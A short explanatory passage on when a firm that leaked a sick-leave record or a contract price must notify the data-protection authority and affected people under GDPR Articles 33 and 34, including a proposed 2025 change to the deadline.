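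The firm must also decide quickly whether to notify anyone. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal-data breach includes unauthorised disclosure to colleagues. Article 33, as adopted in 2016, requires the organisation to notify the data-protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the organisation to tell the people affected as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting notification of the authority to high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours, so the firm should check which version is in force.

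The sick-leave record contains health data, which GDPR protects more strictly, so the firm should assume it must notify the authority unless it can explain why the risk is low. A leaked contract price with no personal data falls outside GDPR, but the contract may require the firm to tell the client. In either case the firm should record what happened and why it did or didn't notify, since GDPR requires a record of every personal-data breach. The firm can contact the authority before finishing its investigation, because Article 33 lets it supply the details in stages.
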